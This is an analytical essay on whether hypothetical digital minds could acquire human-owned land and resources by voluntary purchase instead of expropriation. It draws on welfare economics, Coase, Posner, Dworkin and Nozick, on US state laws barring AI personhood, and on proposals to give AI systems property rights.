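# Could Digital Minds Buy Human Property Instead of Taking It?

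## What dispute is the sale proposal meant to settle?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It might be a close simulation of a human brain or an AI system with a quite different design. Philosophers who write about digital minds usually assume that these minds' interests would matter morally, so that hurting one would wrong it, as hurting a person or a dog does. Nobody has shown that any such mind exists, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls them "largely hypothetical" for now. Early in 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 researchers and forecasters about computer systems with subjective experience (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The median answers were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one exists by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that the results may be skewed because many respondents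 came from circles that already take the subject seriously.

Digital minds would need electricity, chips and somewhere to put them, and humans own nearly all of these. Some moral theories imply that humans should hand them over. One proposal for avoiding a fight is for digital minds to buy what they want at prices the owners accept.

### Minds that get more out of resources

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out that argument in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They define a super-beneficiary as a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from every sacrifice others make that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Nozick meant it as an objection to utilitarianism.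 Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might build one, and they list nine ways this could happen, three of which matter most for property.

One is a low cost of living. A digital mind needs no food, housing or medicine. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 months of life instead of one, which would be a strong reason to favour the digital minds in a shortage. The numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured them. David Mathers, who reviewed the paper for the research group Arb, complains in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that Shulman and Bostrom call low living costs plausible but give hardly any evidence beyond the falling price of hardware.

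Another route is speed. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind with humanlike abilities could perhaps think thousands of times faster than a person. At a thousand times human speed, it would experience a thousand years in each calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom argue that we should count this subjective time. They also note that running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, at least until speeds approach the limits of the technology, so the speed-up doesn't produce more experience per chip. But it does let a single individual keep buying more life at a fairly steady price, which no human billionaire can do.

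Digital minds could also multiply much faster than humans. A human baby takes nine months to produce and decades to educate, while a copied digital mind is an adult immediately. With enough spare hardware, one such mind could become a thousand within a day, each with its own claim to resources. Mathers objects that this only raises the number of minds, while the definition of a super-beneficiary concerns how much welfare each unit of resource yields. He is right about the definition. Copying still matters for property, because there is always another mind for whom the next server is worth as much as the last one was, whereas a human gets much less from a second house than from a first.

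Most of the people Caviola and Saad surveyed were sceptical about super-beneficiaries. Their median estimate was that, ten years after the first digital mind, 7.5% of all digital welfare would come from minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare. The most common estimate was zero. Some saw no commercial reason to build such minds, and others doubted that "a thousand times a human's capacity" means anything. But the survey question was about the capacity of individual minds, while Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries by how efficiently they turn resources into welfare. A thousand digital minds that need few resources, each with an ordinary human capacity for happiness, would not count towards the share in the survey question, but they could still get far more welfare from a power station than its owner does.

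### The conflict, and a compromise with a gap in it

Simple utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. If super-beneficiaries exist, Shulman and Bostrom conclude, this view implies that humans ought to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful to them. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong however much good they do, typically disagree. They think that giving your own house to a needier being is admirable but not required, and that giving away your neighbour's is forbidden.

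Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary political principles, not just utilitarianism, could strip humans of their wealth. If fast-copying digital minds have an equal right to a basic income, the treasury either runs out of money or cuts the payment to a level that can support a digital mind but not a human. If they have equal votes, they soon form an enormous majority and control taxes, benefits and the system of property rights itself. Mathers has a fair reply that addresses the basic income but not the votes. Many welfare states pay disabled people more because they need more, and few call that discrimination, so a state could pay humans more for the same reason.

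Shulman and Bostrom look for a way out by comparing three divisions of everything there is:

- 100% of resources to humans
- 100% to super-beneficiaries
- 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans

Someone who simply adds up welfare would rate the mixed division about 99.99% as good as giving everything to super-beneficiaries. They suggest it may be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because an economy full of digital minds would be much richer than today's. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times everything humanity owns now. Both sides should therefore be willing to give up their chance of total victory for a better chance of the compromise.

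The claim that 0.01% of total wealth would give humans 90% of the benefit of having all of it is less secure than it looks. Mathers notes that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they reach 90%, and guesses that they rely on diminishing returns: past some standard of living, more wealth hardly helps. The figure then depends heavily on how fast the returns diminish. If human benefit rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption in economics, and is zero at today's level, total wealth would have to grow by a factor of 10<sup>40</sup> before the 0.01% share gave humans 90% of the benefit of the whole. So the figure requires human benefit to flatten out much sooner than a logarithm does. It might, but Mathers also notes that Bostrom thought, in an earlier paper, that new technology might open up expensive ways for humans to live far better lives.

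The exact share is debatable. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) repeat the 99.99% comparison and then tentatively suggest minimum shares for humans, with less confidence as the shares get larger. One is a quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each person, which comes to 0.0008% for eight billion people. Another is around 10% for all of present-day humanity, a thousand times the 0.01% in the original compromise.

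The compromise lacks a mechanism. Shulman and Bostrom say that describing a future in which humans and digital minds both do well is easier than finding an arrangement that stops one from later trampling the other. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold human rights and privileges, but they worry about whether it is acceptable to engineer someone's agreement in advance. They do not say how a farm or a power station would pass from a human to a digital mind.

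### Four ways for property to change hands

Suppose a farm is worth $1 million to its human owner, meaning that this is the least she would accept for it. A digital mind would pay up to $3 million for the farm so that it could fill the fields with computers. The farm can reach the digital mind in four ways. The owner can give it away or sell it, or someone can take it from her, either paying a sum she did not agree to or paying nothing. Both kinds of taking are expropriation.

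Lawyers' standard vocabulary for the differences comes from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). They use "entitlement" to mean the law's decision about who wins when two people want incompatible things. How to protect the winner is a separate choice, and they distinguish three kinds of protection.

Under a property rule, anyone who wants something must buy it from its holder at a price the holder agrees to. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it by paying the value the state sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. An inalienable entitlement is one that the law does not let its holder sell.

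Calabresi and Melamed's example is a landowner called Taney, who says his plot is worth $12,000 to him after several neighbours have sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing, or he may love the place. Under a property rule, he keeps the plot until someone meets his price, whether or not he is bluffing. Under a liability rule, he gets what officials think the land is worth, probably about $10,000, and loses $2,000 of value if he was telling the truth. The same house can have all three kinds of protection. A private buyer must bargain for it, the government can take it for a road under its power of eminent domain, and the law will not recognise a sale its owner makes while drunk.

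Gifts and sales fall under property rules, while a liability rule permits taking with payment. A statute that forbade humans to sell land to digital minds would make the land inalienable to that extent. Taking without payment means that the owner had no effective protection, even with a title deed. Calabresi and Melamed stress this last point. If Taney owns a cabbage patch and his bigger neighbour wants a cabbage, the neighbour will get one unless the state steps in. Digital minds would be in the neighbour's position in any future where they are more capable than people.

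Economists assess the same four transfers by asking who ends up better off. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) singled out changes "which benefit some people without damaging others". These are called Pareto improvements, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If the farm sells for $2 million, the owner and the digital mind are each $1 million better off by their own reckoning, so the sale is a Pareto improvement if it harms nobody else.

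The test for a Kaldor–Hicks improvement is weaker. The winners must gain enough that they could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead, but they need not actually do it. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* gives Nicholas Kaldor's own example, Britain's repeal of its grain tariffs in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. Kaldor thought it was enough that the gains could have covered the landowners' losses, and that politicians should decide whether to pay them. By this standard, seizing the farm without payment is an improvement, since the digital mind gains $3 million of value and the owner loses only $1 million.

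Taking with payment can fall on either side of the line. If officials award the owner $1.2 million, she comes out ahead, and the seizure is a Pareto improvement in money terms. If she would really have refused anything under $2.5 million, the same award leaves her much worse off, and the seizure is an improvement only in Kaldor and Hicks's sense. It all turns on a number in the owner's head that the officials have to guess. (The vocabulary can mislead here: Calabresi and Melamed use "Pareto optimality" for a test of whether winners could compensate losers.)

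The Kaldor–Hicks test has two further weaknesses. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass the test. And in practice analysts usually apply it by adding up what people would pay, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law* explains, depends partly on what they are able to pay. A digital mind that would get enormous happiness from the farm but has no money adds nothing to that sum. So "the farm is worth more to the digital mind" can mean that the digital mind would gain more welfare from it, which is the meaning the moral argument for transfer uses, or that it would pay more for it, which is what a market responds to.

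### The proposal and its conditions

The holdings at issue include land, energy supplies, computing hardware, and shares in companies, which give their owners a claim on income from the companies' assets. They also include claims on future resources, but Bostrom and Shulman observe that the overwhelming majority of resources even within the Solar System are in outer space, where existing property arrangements offer no stable framework. If those resources have no owners, nobody can sell them, so most of the 99.99% might never belong to humans unless some law first gave people a stake in it that they could sell.

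Under the proposal, a digital mind that would gain more from a human-owned holding than its owner does may acquire it only by paying a price the owner accepts. An owner who accepts no offer keeps the holding. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a property rule protects human property against digital minds, with no exception that lets super-beneficiaries take it at an official price and no general ban on selling to them. Resources move towards those who get more from them, as the utilitarian wants, without anyone losing something they haven't agreed to give up, which is the deontologist's concern. Neither gets everything, since no human has a duty to sell and nothing guarantees that the result comes anywhere near 99.99%.

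For the proposal to work, a good many things have to be true:

1. Digital minds exist, their interests matter, and they really do get more from the holdings than humans do.
2. The law lets them own things, make contracts and pay. At present it generally treats AI systems as tools or products that cannot hold assets in their own right, according to *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026). There is a case for giving digital people such rights in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), along with a warning that some rights could make it easier for them to take over.
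3. They have money, even if copying drives their wages down towards the bare cost of running them.
4. They would rather buy than take, or something stops them from taking. The blogger guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs with property of their own would have a stake in keeping the legal system intact.
5. Human owners have a price, and it is no higher than the most a digital mind would pay.
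6. Buyers and sellers can find that price without spending the gains on haggling. The Coase theorem, the best-known argument that bargaining puts resources to efficient use, assumes that bargaining costs nothing.
7. The owner's yes is informed and free enough to count as consent, even when the buyer is far cleverer than she is.
8. The sale does not do so much harm to people outside it that it cancels what the buyer and seller gain.

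## Why would a willing sale be both efficient and consented to?

The economic case for sale goes back to Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which is about businesses that harm their neighbours. Most economists then wanted a factory to pay damages or a tax for its smoke. Coase thought they had overlooked the harm that stopping the smoke would do to the factory, and that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. A plot of land that a human and a digital mind both want presents the same problem, because giving it to one means the other goes without.

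### Coase's farmer and rancher

In Coase's main example, a rancher's cattle stray into a farmer's field and destroy $3 worth of crop. The crop sells for $12 and costs $10 to grow, so the farmer earns $2. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, the farmer still earns $2 and the rancher loses $3. The rancher would gain by paying the farmer anything less than $3 not to plant, and the farmer would accept anything above $2. So they agree on a price between $2 and $3, and the farmer leaves the field to the cattle.

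Coase argues that the law affects who pays whom but not what happens to the field. If the rancher owed nothing, the field would still go unplanted, because the farmer would get only $9 for a crop that cost him $10 to grow. He could pay the rancher to keep the cattle away, but he would offer at most the $2 the field can earn without them. A rancher who was willing to cover $3 of damage would refuse.

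This result requires clear rights, because nobody can buy a right until the law establishes who holds it, and it requires bargaining to cost nothing. If both conditions hold, the field goes to whoever values it most in money. Coase says little about the price, except that it depends on how shrewdly the two men bargain, and he treats it as a question of how wealth is divided between them.

Coase makes the same point about an 1879 case in which a London doctor sued a confectioner whose machinery shook his consulting room. The court let the doctor stop the machines, and the judges believed they were deciding how people would use the neighbourhood. Coase replies that if the machines earned the confectioner more than they cost the doctor, the confectioner could have bought the doctor's permission. The ruling determined how the land was used only if bargaining would have cost more than it gained.

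Coase calls costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption" and lists what people have to do: find the other party, explain what they want, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone sticks to it. The bargaining result takes up only 14 pages of Coase's 44-page paper, according to Medema (2020) in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, and Coase meant it as a useful fiction. Another economist, George Stigler, named it the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook.

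Medema separates two claims that people call the Coase theorem. The first is that rational parties who can bargain without transaction costs will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights to begin with. The second is that they will reach the same outcome regardless of who starts with the rights. Medema thinks the first claim is sound if everyone also knows what everyone else wants, since people can bluff when they can hide the most they would pay or the least they would accept. The second claim needs much stronger conditions, and it could easily fail where digital minds and humans want the same land.

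### A plot worth 100 to its owner and 160 to a buyer

Suppose a human would sell a plot of land for no less than $100,000, and a digital mind would pay up to $160,000 for it. Any price between those figures leaves both of them better off. At a price *p*, the owner gains *p* − $100,000 and the digital mind gains $160,000 − *p*. These gains always add up to $60,000, which economists call the surplus. The digital mind gets nearly all of the surplus at a price of $105,000, and the owner does at $155,000.

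The digital mind could also take the plot. These are the results, measured against leaving things as they are:

| What happens | Owner | Digital mind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital mind buys the plot for 130 | +30 | +30 | +60 |
| Digital mind takes it and pays 90 | −10 | +70 | +60 |
| Digital mind takes it and pays nothing | −100 | +160 | +60 |

All three rows have the same total, so the total alone gives no reason to prefer one. All three pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, but only the sale is a Pareto improvement.

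But the totals match only because the example stipulates that the plot is worth more to the digital mind. In real life, nobody is given that information. Suppose officials let digital minds take plots like this one for 90. A digital mind that values the plot at 95 gains 5 by taking it, while the owner, who values it at 100, loses 10, so the seizure destroys value. If digital minds can take land for nothing, one that values the plot at 1 will take it too. Neither transfer would happen if the buyer needed the owner's agreement, because it would have to offer at least 100 and would do that only if the plot were worth at least 100 to it.

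### If the winner could pay, why not make it pay?

The central argument for purchase starts from the Kaldor–Hicks test, which a seizure passes only if the taker could pay the owner's price and still come out ahead. In that case, the taker could buy the property instead. If it can't afford her price, its gain is smaller than her loss, and the seizure fails the test. Purchase therefore seems to produce exactly the transfers that pass the test. Seizure adds only transfers that are inefficient, or efficient ones in which the owner gets less than she would have accepted.

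The argument is good, but it rests on several assumptions. The most important is that the two sides can agree on a price without much effort or expense.

If haggling over the plot would cost 70, that would exceed the surplus of 60 and no sale would happen. An official who could transfer the plot at a cost of 10 would still produce a net gain of 50. Coase accepts that rights change hands through the market only when the gain exceeds the cost of arranging the sale. He adds that alternatives such as government regulation have costs too, so a failed sale doesn't prove that a seizure would do better. How often bargaining fails depends largely on how much information the parties hide and how many owners must agree.

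The argument also depends on the winner being able to turn its gain into money. Medema points out that a shortage of cash is no obstacle when the gain is itself wealth. If the plot will bring in income worth 160, a penniless digital mind can borrow the price and repay the loan. But a gain that exists only in someone's experience provides no money for repayment. If a digital mind would use the plot to run itself for a thousand happy years, earning nothing, its claim fails the Kaldor–Hicks test. The argument therefore works against defenses of seizure based on economic efficiency, but not against the utilitarian view that the plot should go wherever it produces the most welfare, whether or not the recipient can pay.

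The argument measures the owner's loss by her asking price. Analysts who use the market price instead may approve a transfer that she would refuse at any price the buyer could offer.

### "You would have agreed"

Someone who takes a plot without paying might claim that the owner would have agreed to the rule that allowed it. Legal scholars argued about this kind of claim around 1980 because those who wanted courts to promote efficiency needed a standard that allows for losers. Glick and Lozada explain that a lawsuit always has a loser, so judges can't restrict themselves to Pareto improvements.

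Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a federal judge, proposed that the law should maximise wealth. By wealth he meant the total money value of things, measured by what people would pay for what they lack and what they would demand for what they own. One objection is that this sacrifices some people to enrich others. Posner (1980), in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm*, replied that the losers had consented. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has consented to the loss, absent fraud or duress. Posner thought a business owner ruined by a competitor had also accepted that risk, in return for a higher expected profit. He called such advance benefits "ex ante" compensation.

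Posner then extended the idea to rules that nobody chose. Suppose drivers must bear their own losses from accidents that are nobody's fault, and this makes insurance cheaper for all of them. He would say that drivers have implicitly consented to the rule, including the one who later gets hurt and receives no compensation.

This reasoning could justify letting digital minds take a great deal of human property. If a law let them take any land without payment, and the resulting economic growth made the average human ten times richer, a woman who lost her farm under this law would supposedly already have been compensated by her better prospects.

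The philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked the goal itself in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). In his example, Derek owns a book that he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, which is cheaper than letting them haggle. Society is now $1 wealthier by Posner's measure, but Dworkin argues that it isn't better in any way. He then supposes that Derek is poor and ill, that the book is one of his few comforts, and that he would sell it only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and will probably never read it. The seizure still raises wealth, though it clearly lowers welfare.

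Like Amartya, a digital mind might outbid a human for a plot just because it is rich. Paying Derek would not fix that, but it would give him something for his loss and a chance to say no.

Dworkin challenged the appeal to consent in *Why Efficiency?* (1980). A rule can be in someone's interest without her having agreed to it. Her interest may be evidence that the rule is fair, but that is a different argument, and its defenders have to make it openly. A lottery player accepts the risk of losing by buying a ticket, but the woman with the farm did nothing comparable. Her answer could also depend on when she was asked. She might have agreed to the law ten years ago, when she didn't know whose farm would be taken, but she would refuse on the day the digital minds arrive. Wealth maximisation gives no reason to count the earlier answer and ignore the later one.

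In *Efficiency, Utility, and Wealth Maximization* (1980), another philosopher, Jules Coleman, criticised Posner for conflating compensation with consent. People can be fully paid for something they never agreed to give up, and they consent without compensation whenever they make a gift. So paying an owner doesn't prove that she consented, and the fact that the winner could have paid her is even weaker evidence. Coleman also observed that the moral appeal of Pareto improvements doesn't carry over to the Kaldor–Hicks test. People seldom have reason to object to a change that leaves them no worse off, but an uncompensated loser has an obvious reason to.

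Posner eventually gave ground. In *The Problems of Jurisprudence* (1990), he wrote that the strongest argument for wealth maximisation was pragmatic rather than moral.

He was right that we accept many losses without payment. If a digital mind opens a shop and takes a human shopkeeper's customers, few people would say it owes her money. But she never owned her customers, and the sale proposal concerns things she does own, such as her building.

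### Nozick on just transfer

Robert Nozick, who invented the utility monster, also gave the best-known account of why actual sale matters. According to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a person is entitled to a holding if she justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or received it through a just transfer from someone entitled to it. Gifts and voluntary exchanges are just transfers, while theft and fraud are not. Another principle covers how to correct past injustices. On this account, entitlement does not depend on how much welfare people get from their holdings. So a utility monster becomes entitled to the plot if the owner sells it, but not just because it would enjoy the plot more.

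The sale at 130 meets this standard if the owner was entitled to the plot and her agreement was valid. Taking the plot for nothing doesn't. Taking it with compensation is harder to judge, and Nozick asks why we shouldn't let people cross each other's boundaries whenever they pay in full.

Nozick's answer is partly that a general right to take and compensate would divide the benefits of exchange unfairly and arbitrarily, because the taker would always get all of them. Full compensation for the plot is 100, which leaves the owner exactly as well off as before and gives the digital mind the entire surplus of 60. In a sale, the owner could have held out for some of that surplus.

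Officials could deal with that objection by setting the award at 130. The owner would then have the same money as if she had sold, but she still would not have had the chance to refuse or to ask for 150. On Nozick's account, that chance is part of what it means for the plot to be hers. But he does allow people to cross some boundaries without consent, provided they pay compensation, when reaching agreement beforehand is impossible or extremely expensive. The arguments from consent and efficiency therefore both weaken when the parties can't bargain at a reasonable cost.

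### Who owns it first

A just transfer passes on whatever title the seller had. If she or her ancestors stole the plot, selling it at a fair price doesn't correct the theft. Efficiency is similarly limited because it doesn't specify who should own what initially, which can determine who owns what in the end.

In the 100/160 example, the digital mind ends up with the plot whoever owns it at first. If the digital mind had owned it from the beginning, a human who would sell it for 100 would be unlikely to offer 160 for it. The only difference is whether the human has the sale money.

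A home can be different. Suppose a woman has savings of 50, and living in a particular house is as good for her as having five times as much money. If she owns the house, she will sell only if she ends up with 250, so she asks for at least 200. If she doesn't own it, she will pay at most 40, because having 10 in the house is as good for her as having 50 elsewhere. A digital mind could earn 160 from the site, whoever owns it first. The table shows what happens in each case, and what would happen if her savings were 300 instead.

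| Her savings | Least she would accept | Most she would pay | Final owner if she owns it first | Final owner if the digital mind owns it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 40 | Human | Digital mind |
| 300 | 1,200 | 240 | Human | Human |

If she has savings of 50, the house stays with whoever owns it first, even though bargaining costs nothing and nobody bluffs. Both outcomes are efficient because neither transfer passes the Kaldor–Hicks test. The digital mind would pay her at most 160 for the house, but she would require 200. If the digital mind owned it, she would offer at most 40, but it would require 160. She can offer less than she would require because she is poorer when she doesn't own the house. Economists call this a wealth effect, and it doesn't depend on her being sentimental or inconsistent.

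Medema reports that Coase thought such effects would normally be small enough to ignore. That seems reasonable for a few cattle in a field, but not for a family's home, and still less for most of what humanity owns. Medema also cites the legal economist Steven Shavell, who suggests that the starting point hardly matters when what's at stake is worth little compared with the parties' assets. The woman with 300 is an example, because she ends up with the house in both cases.

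Dworkin made a similar point against Posner, using the example of a woman's right to her own labour. If she holds that right, she won't sell it, but if a master holds it, she may be unable to buy it back. A rule that gives the right to whoever would pay most can't determine who should have it in the first place, because what she can pay depends on whether she already has it. The book chapter *Consent* criticizes Posner's scheme for in effect auctioning resources to the highest bidder. When the bidders include digital minds, the outcome depends heavily on what each side already owns.

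Defenders of the Coase theorem reply that wealth effects needn't arise when the law changes rights that people already hold, because full compensation would leave their wealth the same. This helps with farms and houses that humans own today, but not with resources that have no owner yet, including nearly everything in space. If governments give those resources to humans, humans will be rich enough to keep whatever they care about and sell the rest. If governments divide them equally among all minds, and digital minds far outnumber humans, most of the wealth will start with digital minds. Bargaining could be efficient from either starting point. Shulman and Bostrom warn that digital minds might have the stronger moral claim to unowned natural resources, so humans could lose out without anyone violating their rights.

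Medema describes an old objection to Coase that bears on the choice of who starts out owning property. If people can collect payments simply by turning up with a claim, more of them will turn up, and the result will be inefficient. The objection has little force for land that already has owners, because the only way to join the group that gets paid is to buy land from someone in it. But if digital minds had a right to use human land unless humans paid them to stay away, every new copy could demand another payment, so a digital mind could make money by copying itself. Leaving existing property with its human owners would avoid this, as would any other fixed list of owners, including one that gave shares to all the digital minds alive on a certain date but none to copies made later.

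## Would digital minds have the money, and would it go where the benefit is greatest?

A guaranteed share of unowned resources would be useless to a digital mind that couldn't legally own anything, and no AI system can own anything today. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, meaning entities that can hold their own rights and duties. Companies can buy land and sue people because they are legal persons, even though few people think companies have feelings. If an AI system offered a farmer $2 million for her land, she could enforce the deal only against the person or company responsible for the system.

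Since 2022, legislators in 12 states have tried to keep it that way by introducing bills to rule out legal personhood for AI. Such bills have become law in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026). AI was an afterthought in Idaho's law, which also covers animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Tennessee's law is specifically about AI and passed the House 93–2 and the Senate 26–6, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

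All four laws broadly prevent AI from holding rights. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would explicitly bar AI from owning property, as well as from marrying or holding corporate office. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI "nonsentient". It defines AI as software or machines "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which would probably include a faithful simulation of a human brain. But Trau reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) that the state's legislators were unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline.

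Other states are still considering the idea. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94–2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), but Oklahoma was not among the four states with a ban by September. That month, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed a bill confirming that AI cannot be a person (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

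These laws change little for now, since AI systems had no rights to lose. AI Frontiers argues that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. Legislatures can repeal the laws, so The Regulatory Review overstates their effect when it complains that they close the question permanently. But digital minds in those four states would need a political majority to change the law before they could buy property.

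A digital mind might get round the bans through a company that owns the field, since the bans do not address whether an AI could run a corporation. However, *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that shell companies and trusts still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. Even if the digital mind chose the field and negotiated the price, those people could resell it and keep the money.

### The case for letting AI systems earn

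The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib want to change the law, mainly for the benefit of humans. In *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, an essay published by the Windfall Trust, they discuss AI systems with human-level intelligence that can pursue long-term goals, some of which their makers never wanted them to have. Under current law, the company that makes such a system owns it, sells its work and keeps the earnings. If the system refuses to work, the company can delete it and train a more obedient one. Goldstein and Salib compare this with slavery and serfdom, and argue that unfree labour harms an economy in four ways:

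- **Less effort.** Workers who can't keep what they earn do as little as they can get away with.
- **Less innovation.** An unfree worker's discovery belongs to the owner, who may not even want it. Slaveholders in the American South opposed machinery that would have reduced the demand for slaves.
- **Misallocated labour.** An owner may keep workers away from the jobs where they would be most useful. Goldstein and Salib doubt that OpenAI would let its best models work as researchers for Anthropic.
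- **Less legal accountability.** An AI that can't make contracts can't bind itself to a promise, and one without assets has nothing to lose in a lawsuit. The law can only punish some human who may not have been at fault.

They cite an estimate that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39–86% and its GDP by nearly 18%. They also note that East German energy workers were less than half as productive as West German ones, and that the roughly 3% of Soviet farmland left in private hands produced 40–60% of the country's food. The Russian figures are the most relevant, because East Germany and the Soviet Union had many problems besides unfree labour, such as bad equipment and prices that didn't reflect supply and demand.

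Whether this applies to AI depends on what the AI wants. A serf slacks off because he would rather do something else. If developers could build minds that wanted nothing more than to do their assigned work, paying them would not make them work harder. Goldstein and Salib reply that nobody knows how to do this reliably, and that AI workers would be harder to punish and monitor than humans. The second claim is doubtful because, unlike a landlord with a serf, a company can read everything its AI produces, rerun it in the same situation and retrain it.

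Their proposed remedy is to give AIs rights to own property and make contracts, plus basic tort rights, which would protect them from threats, extortion and injury. A companion article, Salib and Goldstein (2026), argues that similar rights would also make violent conflict between AIs and humans less likely. Developers would still have a reason to build AIs, because the law could give them a share of the AIs' earnings. A digital mind that wanted to buy human property could therefore owe its developer a large share of its income from the start.

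Goldstein and Salib accept that AIs with property would take resources that humans could have had, but think growth would make up for it. If AIs ended up with half of everything, humans would still be better off once the economy was more than twice as big as it would have been without AI rights. If these rights raised growth from 3% a year to 5%, that would take about 36 years. But this assumes that the AIs' share stops at half. If the human share kept shrinking by 2% a year, AI rights would never make humans better off.

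Goldstein and Salib would deal with inequality by taxing large fortunes, whether humans or AIs hold them. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, analyse a tax of this kind on AI systems that produce most of the economy's output and absorb a growing share of it themselves. They ask how much of the AIs' capital humans should "harvest" each year rather than leave to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which humans discount the future, usually put at around 4% a year. The harvest is meant for human consumption, so anyone who also counted the AIs' welfare would have a reason to take less. Goldstein and Salib's own argument gives another reason to limit the tax, because if AIs work harder when they keep what they earn, heavy taxes will make them work less hard.

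### Where the money might come from

Even with full legal rights, most digital minds might earn very little. The economist Anton Korinek shows why in a model that treats humans and machines alike, as entities that supply labour and use up resources (*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, 2018). In a simple version, output is

*Y* = *T*<sup>α</sup>(*A*<sub>h</sub>*L*<sub>h</sub> + *A*<sub>m</sub>*L*<sub>m</sub>)<sup>1−α</sup>

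where *T* is a fixed supply of something like land or energy, *L*<sub>h</sub> and *L*<sub>m</sub> are the amounts of human and machine labour, and *A*<sub>h</sub> and *A*<sub>m</sub> are how productive each kind is. Since the land is fixed, each extra machine adds less than the last one did, and wages fall. If machines can multiply cheaply, they will do so until a machine's wage only just covers its running costs.

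If humans own all the land, they also get all the rent. Suppose land earns 30% of total income and machines do all the work. Machines then receive the other 70% and spend all of it on staying switched on. Korinek says such machines could be described as "emancipated but broke".

Digital minds on subsistence wages could still end up using a lot of land. If a field full of computers earns enough to pay for itself, some company will offer the farmer a good price and recover the money from the work done there. But the minds can't buy anything for their own benefit, such as a year of running without having to work.

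A digital mind could escape poverty by inventing something, if the law let it own the invention. Copying drives down the wage for work that any copy can do, but a patent would stop the copies from selling the same invention. Patents would make a few digital minds rich but wouldn't help the rest much.

Borrowing works for a digital mind that expects to earn more than it costs to run. A mind whose wages barely cover its electricity has nothing left for repayments, so no sensible lender would lend to it. It may also have no collateral, unless the law lets lenders seize the mind itself, which would bring back the ownership that Goldstein and Salib want to end.

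Some people might give money to digital minds because they love them. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* describes members of an online community who wear engagement rings for their AI companions. In one of its hypotheticals, a rich, lonely novelist pays $5 million for an artificial companion. If the law let him marry it, the companion could inherit from him without a will. The chapter opposes such marriages, partly because a company would still control the companion and could change or end it. Money left to the companion might therefore go to the company in practice.

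Governments could also give digital minds money, but the source of that money matters a great deal. Suppose a woman would sell a plot of land for no less than $100,000, but the digital mind that wants it has only $50,000. The government taxes her $50,000 and gives it to the digital mind, which then pays her full price. Although she sold willingly, she ends up without the land and with only $50,000 more than she started with, exactly as if officials had seized the land and paid her half of her minimum price.

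If a million taxpayers each paid five cents instead, she would be fully compensated and nobody would notice the cost. But the taxpayers still would not have agreed to it individually, and the sums would not stay small if a billion digital minds needed the same help. The tax could still be justified, since most people who believe in property rights accept some taxation, but its supporters would have to defend it as a tax. They can't claim that everyone consented just because the owner agreed to sell.

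### Who owns the capital when machines do the work?

Investment is the remaining source of income, and it could become the most important. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider who would get rich if machines could do every job. Accumulating capital (everything productive besides labour) has tended to raise wages so far, because extra tools have needed workers to operate them. Robots could do that work instead, so Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to owners of capital to rise towards 100%. Without redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to those who started out richest, saved the most, invested for long-run growth and committed themselves to keep doing so.

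Trammell and Patel are thinking of human dynasties, but digital minds could do well on every count except starting wealth. Suppose a digital mind has $1,000 and a human has $1 million, and both earn 20% a year. If the human spends half of her returns and the digital mind reinvests everything, it will overtake her in about 80 years. If they both earn 4% instead, it will take more than 350 years.

A digital mind might not earn the same return as she does, though. Trammell and Patel note that the best investments are often open only to large private investors, and that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. This limited access would hold back a digital mind with $1,000 just as it does a human with $1,000.

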